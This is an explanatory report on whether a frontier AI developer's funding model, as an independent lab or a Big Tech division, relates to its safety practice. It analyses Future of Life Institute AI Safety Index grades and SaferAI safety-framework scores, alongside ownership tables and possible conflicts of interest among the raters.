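# What external AI safety ratings show about funding model and safety practice

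## What is the funding-model question, and which companies fall on each side?

The funding-model question is whether the way a frontier AI developer is funded makes it more or less careful about the dangers of its own models. Frontier developers train the most capable general-purpose AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, which takes a great deal of money. Some, such as OpenAI and Anthropic, raise money from investors and sell access to their models. Others are part of technology companies that already make large profits from advertising, shopping or cloud computing, as Google DeepMind is part of Google's parent, Alphabet.

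Those dangers range from chatbots that encourage self-harm to models that escape human control. Most of the large American developers have published a safety framework, a policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from their most capable models. A framework typically lists dangerous abilities to test for (such as help with biological weapons), sets a threshold for each, and names the safeguards required once a model crosses it. The companies write these policies themselves and can rewrite them. According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development unilaterally if a model came close to a danger threshold.

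Several organisations grade AI developers on safety. They rely mostly on public documents, because outsiders cannot easily see a company's safety practice, meaning what it does to find, limit and oversee the risks of its models. The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, publishes the FLI Index. Its Summer 2026 edition covers nine companies, with Anthropic graded highest at C+ and Mistral lowest at F. SaferAI, another nonprofit, gives percentage scores to safety frameworks alone. FLI itself has long pressed for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*.

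### Two versions of the hypothesis

A developer's funding model is where its money comes from and who controls it. An independent lab is a developer whose main business is AI models and that has no parent company, so it depends on investors and its own sales for money. A Big Tech division is an AI unit inside a larger technology company whose other businesses help pay for it. The funding-model hypothesis is that this difference, other things equal, changes how careful a developer is. People who believe it disagree about which type is more careful.

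One version has the independent labs as the less careful group, because they can never stop raising money and selling. Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, two former members of OpenAI's board, gave the general argument in The Economist in May 2024: on their experience, a company's self-governance cannot reliably hold out against the pressure of profit. (They wanted governments to regulate every developer, so they were not recommending Big Tech as the safer home.)

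OpenAI's fundraising in 2026 illustrates the pressure to release models quickly. Investors committed $122 billion in a round that closed in March (EconoTimes, *Financial Times Reports OpenAI Seeks $20 Billion at $1.25 Trillion Valuation*, 2026). By September the company wanted another $30 billion, at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion. Investor interest fell short, so OpenAI cut the target to at most $20 billion at $1.25 trillion and delayed its expected stock-market listing to the first half of 2027 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues*, 2026). At the start of November it had secured about $11 billion, led by investors from the United Arab Emirates and the fund manager Coatue (HedgeCo.Net, *OpenAI Cut Its Funding Round Target to Up to $20 Billion*, 2026). A company in that position loses revenue if it holds back a finished model for another two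 months of testing, just when investors are examining its revenue most closely.

Selling can also reward care, which weakens the argument. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said in November that business customers bring in most of its revenue, as Kitson reported in *OpenAI expects to be ready for an IPO in 2027* (2026). Businesses have lawyers and reputations, so a supplier whose model leaks their data or insults their customers will probably lose the contract. It is less clear how far this incentive extends to the catastrophic risks that the scorecards stress, since no single customer bears those.

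In the other version, the divisions are the less careful group. They have a rich parent, but they have to fit its product plans and, through it, answer to its shareholders. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who left Google in 2023 after a decade there, told The New York Times that May that Google had been a careful steward of the technology until Microsoft put a chatbot into its Bing search engine. That threatened Google's core business, and Google began racing to release the same kind of product. A division's managers have little standing to refuse in such a case. DeepMind had spent years asking for a more independent legal structure, and Google turned it down in 2021, as The Wall Street Journal reported at the time.

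An independent lab can at least try to write its purpose into its governing documents. Anthropic makes this case for itself in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which it filed before selling shares to the public. It is a public benefit corporation, which must legally balance stockholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. A Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake, can elect a majority of the board. These arrangements don't guarantee careful decisions, and the trustees could be timid, but a division has no equivalent unless its parent grants one.

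Hinton's account cuts both ways, of course. The same Google that raced after 2022 had earlier been able to wait, and could afford to because advertising paid the bills and a bad release would have hurt a valuable name. So the two versions lead to different predictions:

- If the need for cash does the damage, divisions should outscore independent labs. Among the independents, those with secure money should outscore those that are short of it, and a lab's scores should slip as it approaches a funding round.
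- If control by a parent does the damage, independent labs should outscore divisions, and a lab's scores should fall after a larger company buys it.

Both pressures could also operate at once and roughly cancel, so a gap of zero between the groups would not show that funding pressure is harmless. Some failings common to both groups would not support either side. Of the four companies that FLI lists as having weakened their pause pledges, two are independent labs and two are divisions. Some of the four made their pledges depend on what competitors do, and that kind of competition affects developers however they are funded.

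### The rated companies

The comparison covers sixteen companies. FLI grades nine of them: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral. The other seven are included because they appear in ratings of safety frameworks, such as SaferAI's. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon appear under their own names because raters often grade the whole company when its AI unit has no separate public identity. The table is current as of December 2026.

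| Company | Owner | Main source of money |
|---|---|---|
| **Independent labs** | | |
| Anthropic | Public shareholders since November 2026; Amazon 14.6%, Google 13.4%; co-founders hold 50.1% of general votes | Share sales; sales of its Claude models |
| OpenAI | Private investors and staff; Microsoft about 27% (March 2026); a nonprofit foundation has control | Investors; subscriptions and business customers |
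| Mistral (France) | Founders and private investors, including the chip-equipment maker ASML | Investors; business and government customers |
| DeepSeek (China) | Founder Liang Wenfeng has control | Liang's hedge fund at first; outside investors since June 2026 |
| Z.ai (China) | Public shareholders since a Hong Kong listing in January 2026 | Investors; business customers |
| Cohere (Canada) | Founders and private investors | Investors; business customers |
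| Magic (US) | Founders and private investors | Venture capital |
| **Big Tech divisions** | | |
| Google DeepMind | Alphabet | Advertising and cloud computing |
| Meta | Public shareholders; Mark Zuckerberg holds most votes | Advertising |
| Alibaba Cloud (China) | Alibaba Group | Online shopping and cloud computing |
| Microsoft | Public shareholders | Software and cloud computing |
| Amazon | Public shareholders | Online shopping and cloud computing |
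| **Hard to place** | | |
| xAI | SpaceX, since February 2026 | SpaceX's launch and satellite business; investors |
| NVIDIA | Public shareholders | AI chips |
| Naver (South Korea) | Public shareholders | Search advertising and online shopping |
| G42 (Abu Dhabi) | Private investors, including the state fund Mubadala and Microsoft | Its own technology businesses; Gulf capital |

xAI is the most important of the hard cases because it is the only one FLI grades. Under the definitions above, it has been a division since SpaceX bought it. But it built its staff and safety policy as an independent lab, and FLI stopped collecting evidence for the Summer 2026 edition on June 3, about four months after the purchase. Elon Musk already ran both companies, so the sale did not change who was in charge. The classification matters because FLI grades only three clear divisions, and adding xAI would make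 it a quarter of the group.

NVIDIA trains models but earns its money by selling chips to nearly every other company in the table, so it gains from AI growth whichever developer does best. Naver is a search and shopping company that builds its own models, so it seems to fit the division definition on a national scale. G42, a group of AI and data-centre businesses with state-linked funding, fits neither definition well.

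Anthropic (2026) priced its initial public offering (IPO) at $83 a share on November 18. The same month, OpenAI postponed its own listing, for which it had filed confidentially in June. Anthropic's IPO was the largest in history and valued the company at $1.5 trillion, according to Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO is largest in history, overtaking SpaceX*. The previous record-holder was SpaceX, which owns xAI.

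Anthropic remains an independent lab after its listing, but it now has public shareholders, as Alphabet does, which narrows one difference between the groups. Those shareholders have unusually little power. The co-founders, through their own company, hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and the trust picks most of the directors. *Five things you need to know ahead of Anthropic's IPO* (Euronews, 2026) describes a set-up that leaves shareholders with little say. Whether this is reassuring depends on how much one trusts the founders and the trustees.

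### Shared owners, suppliers and customers

Companies in the table's two columns have close financial ties. Amazon and Google together own 28% of Anthropic and have invested roughly $51 billion in it, according to *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (Lichtenberg, 2026). Amazon also holds notes that it could convert into more shares, which would raise its stake from 14.6% to 23.6%. None of this stock carries a vote, so Big Tech has supplied a good part of Anthropic's money without gaining formal control of the company.

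Amazon and Google can also influence Anthropic without votes, because they rent it the chips on which its models run. Lichtenberg reports from the prospectus that Anthropic must pay at least $121.3 billion or so to Google by July 2033 and $110 billion to Amazon by April 2036, whether or not it uses the capacity. Anthropic sold 956 million of the 980 million shares in its IPO, the largest share sale ever held, and existing holders sold the rest. At $83 a share, Anthropic raised about $79 billion before fees. *Amazon and Google to hold nearly 30% of Anthropic after IPO* (Technopolis News, 2026) reports that a group of chip and cloud companies bought another $26 billion of non-voting stock privately, with Google and NVIDIA taking $10 billion each. The two cloud commitments total about $231 billion, or about 2.2 times what Anthropic raised from the IPO and the private sale combined.

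Anthropic's need for cash bears on the first version of the hypothesis. Although it has just raised $105 billion, it has fixed bills for a decade and must sell a great deal to pay them. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) put its losses for the year at more than $80 billion. Euronews describes losses in the tens of billions as paper losses, meaning accounting entries rather than cash spent, so the figure overstates the immediate strain. Anthropic told investors to expect investments that "may seem irresponsibly large at first glance".

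Anthropic's big investors are also a sales channel for it. About 44% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came through the cloud marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft, up from 11% in 2023. All three also sell rival models. Anthropic acknowledged in its filing that the resulting conflicts of interest are hard to foresee or manage. Lina Khan, who opened an inquiry into such deals as head of the US Federal Trade Commission, has raised a similar concern.

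OpenAI's tie to Microsoft is older. A commentary on Microsoft's accounts, reposted on bubbles.town, estimated that Microsoft held about 27% of OpenAI, counting all convertible holdings as shares, and had provided $11.8 billion of a promised $13 billion by the end of March 2026. New share sales to other investors will tend to shrink that percentage. OpenAI now also brings in revenue for Microsoft. It accounted for $10 billion in the quarter to September 30, about 11% of Microsoft's total, according to Bishop's *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (2026). The table lists Microsoft as a division, but a fair share of its AI income depends on an independent lab.

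Until June 2026, DeepSeek was the clearest exception to this pattern because it had neither a technology parent nor outside investors. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, funded it through High-Flyer, a hedge fund he also founded. That June, DeepSeek closed its first outside round at more than $7 billion. *DeepSeek closes $7bn-plus round with an unusual structure* (Dina, 2026) reports that Liang put in a controlling share and that the top backers were the internet company Tencent and the battery maker CATL. Company records from November also list the state-owned telecoms groups China Mobile and China Telecom as investors, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser*. DeepSeek remains an independent lab because Liang still controls it. FLI gave it an F based on evidence from before the round closed, which counts against the idea that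 freedom from investors is enough to make a lab careful.

### Confounders

DeepSeek's grade could have causes that have nothing to do with a hedge fund. A confounder is something that affects both things being compared, and so can create a link between them or hide one. In any primary school, children with bigger feet read better, because older children have both bigger feet and more years of lessons. Among children of the same age, the link should mostly disappear.

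Founding culture, meaning the aims and beliefs about AI risk that guided a company's start and first hires, is an obvious candidate to explain both an AI developer's independence and its safety score. People who found a company because advanced AI frightens them may well prefer to stay outside a large corporation, and they will also tend to hire safety researchers early. Their company would then be independent and score well even if its funding had contributed nothing to the score.

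A confounder can also hide a real effect. Three of the five independent labs that FLI grades are outside the United States, compared with one of the three labs that are clearly divisions of larger companies. FLI notes that the ratings of Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud largely reflect Chinese regulation rather than leadership by the companies. If being outside the United States lowers scores for reasons unrelated to funding, it lowers the independent group's scores more, which could hide an advantage of independence.

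In the school example, the solution was to compare similar children, which is feasible with hundreds of them. FLI rates only nine companies. Its closest equivalent is a comparison of three Chinese companies that answer to the same national regulators. Z.ai and DeepSeek are independent labs, while Alibaba Cloud is a division of a larger company.

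## How does the Future of Life Institute grade AI companies, and what grades has it given?

In the Summer 2026 edition of the FLI Index, where an A is worth 4.0, Alibaba Cloud scored 0.87, about the same as Z.ai (0.88) and well above DeepSeek (0.47). Alibaba Cloud is the only one of the three that is a division of a larger company. Seven months earlier, DeepSeek had scored 1.02, slightly more than Alibaba Cloud. Interpreting averages of these scores by funding model requires knowing how FLI produces the scores and how much they change for reasons that have little to do with safety.

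### From evidence to score

To choose which companies to grade for its Summer 2026 edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) looked for developers that had models near the top of the Arena leaderboard, a public ranking of AI models, on April 11 and were still investing in new ones. It also wanted at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Mistral was included for the first time. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten on that date, but FLI kept it for one more edition because the company was still doing ambitious research.

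FLI's staff then gather evidence on 37 indicators, sorted into six domains:

- Risk assessment (6 indicators) covers the tests a company runs on its current models, for instance for skill at cyberattacks, and whether outsiders get to check them.
- Current harms (9) covers results on standard safety tests, watermarking, user privacy, publicly reported incidents and military use.
- Safety frameworks (4) covers how well the published policy identifies, measures and treats risks, and who has the authority to act on it.
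- Existential safety (4) covers plans and research for keeping control of AI that matches or exceeds human abilities.
- Governance and accountability (4) covers the company's legal structure and its treatment of whistleblowers.
- Information sharing (10) covers what the company publishes about its models, which voluntary pledges it has signed, and how it lobbies.

Most of the evidence comes from public model documentation, research papers, policies and press reports, which FLI stopped collecting on June 3. To fill gaps, FLI also emailed the companies a 35-question survey in April, and five of the nine replied. Some of the material comes from other raters. SaferAI provided FLI's indicators for safety frameworks, along with the evidence behind SaferAI's own ratings. FLI's reviewers do the scoring, but the shared indicators and evidence mean that FLI's and SaferAI's ratings of a company's framework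 are not fully independent.

FLI sent grading sheets containing the evidence to seven reviewers, most of them university researchers in AI or its governance. Each reviewer grades the domains they know, giving a company one grade from A+ to F for the whole domain, not for each indicator inside it. The indicators have no fixed weights, so one reviewer may care mainly about a company's outside testing and another about its bug bounties (payments to people who report flaws). The sheets do define each grade in absolute terms. In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), a C in risk assessment meant a serious effort with notable limitations, and an F meant the company had not seriously engaged.

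The arithmetic is simple. An A+ counts as 4.3, an A as 4.0, an A- as 3.7, a B+ as 3.3, and so on down to 0.7 for a D- and 0 for an F. FLI averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, then averages the six domains. OpenAI's scores in the Winter 2025 edition, the latest for which the Future of Life Institute printed domain scores as numbers, show how this works:

(3.00 + 1.77 + 2.55 + 1.00 + 2.54 + 3.00) ÷ 6 = 13.86 ÷ 6 = 2.31

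FLI then converts the result back into a letter grade. Based on the published scores, it appears to round down to the nearest grade, so a 2.31 earns a C+ (worth 2.3) but a 2.29 would earn a C.

Each domain counts for a sixth of the total, so an indicator matters more in a domain with fewer indicators. If a reviewer weighted the indicators within each domain equally, each of the four governance indicators would make up 1/24 of the overall score, and each of the ten information-sharing indicators would make up 1/60. A company's legal structure would then count two and a half times as much as its signature on a voluntary code.

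### The Summer 2026 grades

The Future of Life Institute published the domain grades for Summer 2026 as letters only.

| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 (C+) | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 (C) | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 (C) | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
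| Meta | 1.32 (D+) | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 (D-) | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | 0.65 (F) | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 (F) | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | 0.33 (F) | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The largest gap between adjacent overall scores is 0.69 points, between Google DeepMind and Meta. Two independent labs and Google DeepMind, a corporate division, are above the gap. Meta, Alibaba Cloud, three independent labs and xAI, which is hard to classify, are below it. Each funding group has companies on both sides, which suggests that funding model doesn't fully explain the scores.

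Existential safety lowers every company's overall grade. No company got more than a D+ in this category, and six of the nine got an F. Reviewers found that even the three leaders had no explicit strategy for keeping control of far more capable systems, and graded them higher than the rest mainly for their research and their support of outside researchers.

Current harms is the only domain in which any company ranked below Meta overall got a better grade than Meta. Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud both got a C-, while Meta got a D-. Reviewers thought Alibaba Cloud's test results were stronger than expected. One reviewer held Meta's child safety record against it, including a jury finding of $375 million. xAI got an F after reports that people had used its Grok chatbot to produce sexual images of minors.

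An F for a domain does not mean a score of zero. Mistral's overall score of 0.33 implies a total of about 1.98 points across six domains. Its D- in information sharing accounts for between 0.7 and 1.0 of those points, so the five domains marked F must total at least about one point. An F covers every average from 0 to just under 0.7, a wider range than any other letter covers, so the numerical scores are much better than the letters for comparing groups of companies.

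### Reading a change between editions

The table below shows the Summer 2026 scores alongside the three earlier sets, which the Future of Life Institute published in December 2024, July 2025 and December 2025. Z.ai appears in the first two editions under its old name, Zhipu AI.

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.13 (C) | 2.64 (C+) | 2.67 (C+) | 2.66 (C+) |
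| OpenAI | 1.32 (D+) | 2.10 (C) | 2.31 (C+) | 2.28 (C) |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 (D+) | 1.76 (C-) | 2.08 (C) | 2.01 (C) |
| Meta | 0.65 (F) | 1.06 (D) | 1.10 (D) | 1.32 (D+) |
| Z.ai | 1.11 (D) | 0.62 (F) | 1.12 (D) | 0.88 (D-) |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 (D-) | 0.87 (D-) |
| xAI | 0.75 (D-) | 1.23 (D) | 1.17 (D) | 0.65 (F) |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 (F) | 1.02 (D) | 0.47 (F) |
| Mistral | – | – | – | 0.33 (F) |

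OpenAI's grade dropped from C+ to C in Summer 2026, and FLI marked the change with a downward arrow on its scorecard. OpenAI's score fell by only 0.03 points, to 2.28, just below the 2.3 boundary between the two grades. Google DeepMind's score fell by 0.07 points, more than twice as much, but its grade stayed at C, with no arrow. FLI's text also calls OpenAI's 2.28 a C+ in one place, although the scorecard lists it as a C.

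A single new reviewer who grades slightly more strictly could lower OpenAI's overall score by 0.03. That is a drop of 0.18 in the sum of the six domain scores. If four reviewers graded each domain, the drop would amount to 0.72 grade points across all 24 grades. Most steps on the scale are worth 0.3 or 0.4, so this is about the same as two reviewers each marking OpenAI down one step in one domain.

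OpenAI's grades fell in risk assessment, governance and information sharing, and rose in current harms and existential safety. These changes nearly cancelled out, so the overall score is a poor guide to them.

DeepSeek's score, by contrast, swung widely, from 0.37 to 1.02 and then to 0.47. Its information-sharing grade moved the most, from an F to a C- and back to a D-. A briefing on Chinese regulation, which the Future of Life Institute began giving reviewers for Winter 2025, plausibly explains the rise. It was meant to keep them from judging Chinese companies purely by American habits of voluntary disclosure, and they credited DeepSeek with helping to write national safety standards. But the Summer 2026 sheets kept that briefing, and all ten information-sharing indicators stayed the same. To earn the lower grade, DeepSeek would have had to become far more secretive within seven months.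 It seems more likely that the reviewers judged much the same thin record differently.

According to FLI's Summer 2026 comments on governance, some reviewers found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others gave weight to the fact that nobody had reported retaliation against whistleblowers there. It is reasonable to give a lack of reports either no credit or a little. The choice matters more at the bottom of the scale, because the step from D- to F is worth 0.7 points, about twice the usual step. If one of four reviewers switches from a D- to an F in one domain, the company's overall score drops by about 0.03, as much as OpenAI's whole decline.

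The scores support this. Between Winter 2025 and Summer 2026, the three leaders' scores changed by an average of 0.04 points, ignoring direction, while those of the other five companies in both editions changed by an average of 0.33. Part of the 0.33 is real change rather than noise, but a difference of 0.1 or 0.2 between two companies in the lower group is very weak evidence of which is more careful.

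Ranks are an even less reliable measure of change, because small differences in score can move a company several places. Axios reported that Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. In Winter 2025, however, only 0.07 points separated fourth from sixth, and all five companies from fourth to eighth were within 0.19 points. Meta's score rose by a moderate 0.22 points, which would also have been enough for fourth place in Winter 2025. xAI's drop of 0.52 points is harder to dismiss. In all four editions, Anthropic has ranked first, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind have taken the next two places.

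### Changing indicators and reviewers

FLI has also changed what it measures. The December 2024 edition had 42 indicators, including carbon offsets and how companies collect data from the web. The Summer 2025 edition had 33, according to the full report's count and itemised list, although the two-page summary gives 34. For Winter 2025, FLI removed two security tests that nobody could repeat on newer models, added a set of tests from the Center for AI Safety and three indicators on public pledges, and moved lobbying from governance to information sharing, which brought the total to 35. Summer 2026 kept all of these and added two indicators on current harms, one for major incidents and one for military use. Military use had been a governance indicator in 2024, but FLI left it out of both 2025 editions.

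FLI made its largest changes to the test between the first two editions, when it rebuilt a good part of it, and scores also changed most over that interval. The scores of the six companies in both editions changed by an average of 0.48 points, compared with 0.26 over the next interval and 0.22 over the latest. OpenAI's rise from 1.32 to 2.10 between December 2024 and July 2025 therefore may not mean that the company had become more careful.

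In the first edition, the Future of Life Institute (FLI) lowered companies' transparency grades by a full step if they did not engage with its survey, which reduced their overall scores by around 0.05 to 0.07 points. Survey participation later became an ordinary indicator. In 2024, FLI also told reviewers that it would add a small bonus for xAI and Zhipu AI because they were smaller companies, but it dropped the idea after the reviewers had the sheets. It reported that the bonus would not have changed the ranking.

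The two indicators added in Summer 2026 explain at most a fifth of xAI's 0.52-point fall in overall score. Both are in the current harms domain, where xAI had scored 0.57 in Winter 2025. A domain score can't go below zero, and the overall score averages six domains, so this domain can have lowered xAI's overall score by at most 0.57 ÷ 6, or about 0.10 points. The rest of the fall came from domains whose indicators had not changed.

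The panel has changed more gradually. It had seven members in December 2024, six in Summer 2025, eight in Winter 2025 and seven in Summer 2026. Four people have served throughout: David Krueger, Tegan Maharaj, Sneha Revanur and Stuart Russell. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known researchers in machine learning, took part only in the first edition. Sharon Li and Yi Zeng joined for Winter 2025. Dylan Hadfield-Menell and Jessica Newman left after that edition, and Robert Trager joined for Summer 2026. Not every reviewer grades every domain, so the group grading a given domain may have changed more than the panel as a whole. At least four people graded each domain in the first edition, and the minimum was three in Winter 2025.

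The Future of Life Institute (FLI) keeps individual grades confidential, so nobody outside it can check how much the change of reviewers mattered. FLI says this encourages candid assessments, which is reasonable, since academics may hesitate to fail a company that could one day give their students access to its models. But it also means that domain scores come without a margin of error. A 2.0 may mean that every reviewer gave a C, or that half gave a B and half a D.

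The averages show that reviewers sometimes disagreed, though not by how much. No grade falls between F, worth 0, and D-, worth 0.7, so any average between those values must mix failing and passing grades. In Winter 2025, FLI gave eight domain grades of F. Six of them had averages between 0.33 and 0.57, so at least one reviewer gave a passing grade in each case. The other two, for DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud in existential safety, had averages of exactly zero, which means every reviewer gave an F.

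### Possible conflicts of interest

FLI has ties to some of the companies it grades. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, also co-founded FLI and has served on its board. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in May 2021. If he still holds any of that stake, he gains when Anthropic, the company FLI grades highest, does well. Elon Musk, who founded xAI, gave FLI $10 million for research grants in 2015. FLI's largest known gift, cryptocurrency then valued at about $665 million, came in 2021 from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Because so much money came from outside the AI industry, FLI has less need to please any AI company.

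However, FLI leaves the grading to outside reviewers, whom it selects for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest. In 2024 the reviewers were volunteers, and FLI favoured academics over people from industry when choosing them. FLI also publishes the evidence sheets, so a company can point to anything missing or wrong. No published account of the method describes Tallinn taking part in the grading. Musk's donation has evidently not led to a good grade for xAI.

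The reviewers have been hard on Anthropic too. One wrote in Summer 2026 that the company's retreat from an earlier pause pledge had "undermined safety frameworks across the board", and the panel criticised its military work. Anthropic's overall score barely changed, however, so a sceptic could argue that the criticism had little effect.

These safeguards cover only the grading. FLI still decides which companies to include, what to measure, what evidence goes into the sheets and who reviews it. Max Tegmark, its president, invited the first panel, and FLI has listed Russell among its advisers. Some outside reviewers have also taken public positions on AI. Revanur runs Encode, which campaigns for AI regulation, and Krueger has called the companies' lack of progress on safety plans "scandalous" in a comment that FLI published with the Summer 2026 grades. A panel this worried about losing control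 of AI will probably grade every company harshly, which doesn't distort comparisons between them. The panel could distort those comparisons, though, if it also looks more favorably on executives who publicly share its worries.

FLI's own campaigns affect the index more directly. Since Winter 2025, one information-sharing indicator has rewarded companies for endorsing FLI's October 2025 statement, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it would be safe and controllable. Another of the ten indicators in that domain rewards companies for answering FLI's survey. If reviewers weighed all ten equally, getting full marks on both rather than none would add 0.2 × 4.0 ÷ 6, or about 0.13 points, to a company's overall score. That could make Z.ai and Alibaba Cloud swap places, but it is small compared with the gap between those two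 and the leaders.

Suppose favouritism linked to Tallinn had raised Anthropic's Summer 2026 score by half a point. Without it, Anthropic would score 2.16 and OpenAI would rank first. The average for the five independent labs would drop by only 0.1, because the other four scores would not change.

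## How do SaferAI and other raters score the same companies, and do they agree?

Other raters largely agree with FLI's ranking, which suggests that it isn't the result of favouritism or an unusual panel. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, also ranks Anthropic first and OpenAI second, although it puts Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. The strength of this evidence depends on what SaferAI measures and how much of SaferAI's material FLI has borrowed.

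### How SaferAI scores a framework

SaferAI reads each company's safety framework and compares it with risk management in aviation, nuclear power and other industries that have had decades to learn how to handle serious hazards. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks*, describe 65 criteria in four groups, which they call dimensions:

- Risk identification covers whether the company lists known dangers, searches for unknown ones and works out how each could lead to harm.
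- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk the company will accept, and whether it has measurable thresholds that trigger safeguards.
- Risk treatment covers the safeguards themselves, against theft of a model, misuse by customers and misbehaviour by the model.
- Risk governance covers who makes the decisions, who checks them and what the company tells outsiders.

Each dimension makes up a quarter of the overall score. Unlike FLI's indicators, the criteria within each dimension have fixed weights, which SaferAI chose according to how much it thinks each criterion matters.

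SaferAI gives each company 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. A zero means the company's framework does not mention the practice, and 50% means a structured approach with important gaps. The steps are smaller at the two ends because SaferAI thinks it takes more precision to distinguish nothing from almost nothing than to distinguish two middling efforts. Two researchers did the first round of scoring, and two others then checked all the scores for consistency. SaferAI published its reasoning and a suggested improvement for each of the 780 scores, which cover 12 companies on 65 criteria. FLI's individual grades are confidential, so SaferAI's are much easier to dispute.

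SaferAI also marks down vague promises. A company that writes "we may consider" a safeguard scores lower than one that writes "we will", because nobody can later show that it failed to consider one. Google DeepMind loses marks for phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

The rule makes sense for a document meant to hold a company to account, but it could be slightly unfair to Big Tech divisions. Writing "will" creates legal exposure, because under California's SB 53 a large developer that violates its own framework risks a fine of up to $1 million. A company with a legal department like Alphabet's might be quicker to write "may", whatever its engineers do. This is a guess, and Meta's relatively firm wording is evidence against it.

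### One criterion, two companies

The Future of Life Institute's *Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025), an evidence sheet for its Summer 2025 edition, lists five companies' scores on SaferAI's criteria. xAI and Anthropic scored very differently on risk tolerance, which is the most risk a company is willing to accept. A company might express it as a number of deaths or an amount of economic damage.

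| What the framework should contain | Weight | xAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| A tolerance for most risks, at least in words | 26.7% | 90% | 25% |
| A tolerance at least partly in numbers, such as scenarios with probabilities | 26.7% | 75% | 0% |
| Numbers for both severity and probability | 26.7% | 50% | 0% |
| A process for setting the tolerance | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| **Weighted score** | | **57%** | **7%** |

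xAI's risk tolerance score is 0.267 × (90 + 75 + 50) + 0.2 × 0 = 57%, and Anthropic's is 0.267 × 25 = 7%. Risk tolerance makes up 35% of its dimension, which makes up a quarter of the overall score. It therefore adds 57 × 0.35 × 0.25 = 5.0 points to xAI's overall score and 0.6 points to Anthropic's.

SaferAI scored xAI eight times as high as Anthropic on one measure because xAI had written down numbers and Anthropic hadn't. Few people would call xAI eight times as careful, and FLI gave it a D that summer. SaferAI scores whether a commitment exists, and Stelling and colleagues accept that a company could set a threshold far too high to be useful and still get the marks.

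As of December 2025, every company scored below 25% on defining its risk tolerance. In August, xAI had replaced its draft framework with a final version that dropped the capability thresholds. That may have lowered its score, although the final version still quantifies catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or over $1 billion in damage.

SaferAI scored Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy instead of its newer Frontier Compliance Framework because the older policy was more comprehensive. The framework, published in December 2025, counts an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in financial damage as a systemic risk. Anthropic might have gained marks here if SaferAI had scored the framework.

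### The December 2025 scores

| Company | Overall | Governance | Treatment | Analysis | Identification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | 49% | 41% | 21% | 26% |
| OpenAI | 33% | 35% | 38% | 28% | 32% |
| G42 | 24% | 38% | 24% | 18% | 17% |
| Meta | 21% | 15% | 20% | 27% | 23% |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | 12% | 27% | 21% | 22% |
| Microsoft | 18% | 25% | 28% | 13% | 7% |
| Amazon | 18% | 21% | 23% | 16% | 11% |
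| xAI | 16% | 16% | 5% | 21% | 22% |
| NVIDIA | 16% | 23% | 14% | 11% | 14% |
| Magic | 11% | 10% | 8% | 14% | 12% |
| Naver | 10% | 18% | 8% | 7% | 7% |
| Cohere | 8% | 7% | 12% | 5% | 7% |

SaferAI's benchmark is deliberately aspirational, so a score of 34% is less dismal than it looks. A company that matched the best provision any rival has adopted on each criterion would score 54%. (The paper's abstract gives 51% because the summary lists the best possible score for risk analysis as 28%, while the full results list it as 39%.) SaferAI's percentages are therefore useful for comparing companies with each other, but not for judging whether FLI's C+ for Anthropic is generous.

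All twelve companies scored 10% or less on looking for kinds of risk not yet identified, and seven scored zero on internal audit. Only Anthropic documents anything like an executive in charge of risk.

Among the companies that FLI also grades, SaferAI's governance scores put Anthropic narrowly ahead of OpenAI and Meta narrowly ahead of Google DeepMind. Over the other three dimensions, OpenAI averages 32.7% and Anthropic 29.3%, while Meta and Google DeepMind tie at 23.3%. Google DeepMind scores 12% for governance, lower than every company except Magic and Cohere. FLI similarly complains in its Summer 2026 recommendations that it is unclear which body inside Google could halt a release without the executives' agreement. This may be harder for a division to fix than for an independent lab, since the people with that authority often work for the parent.

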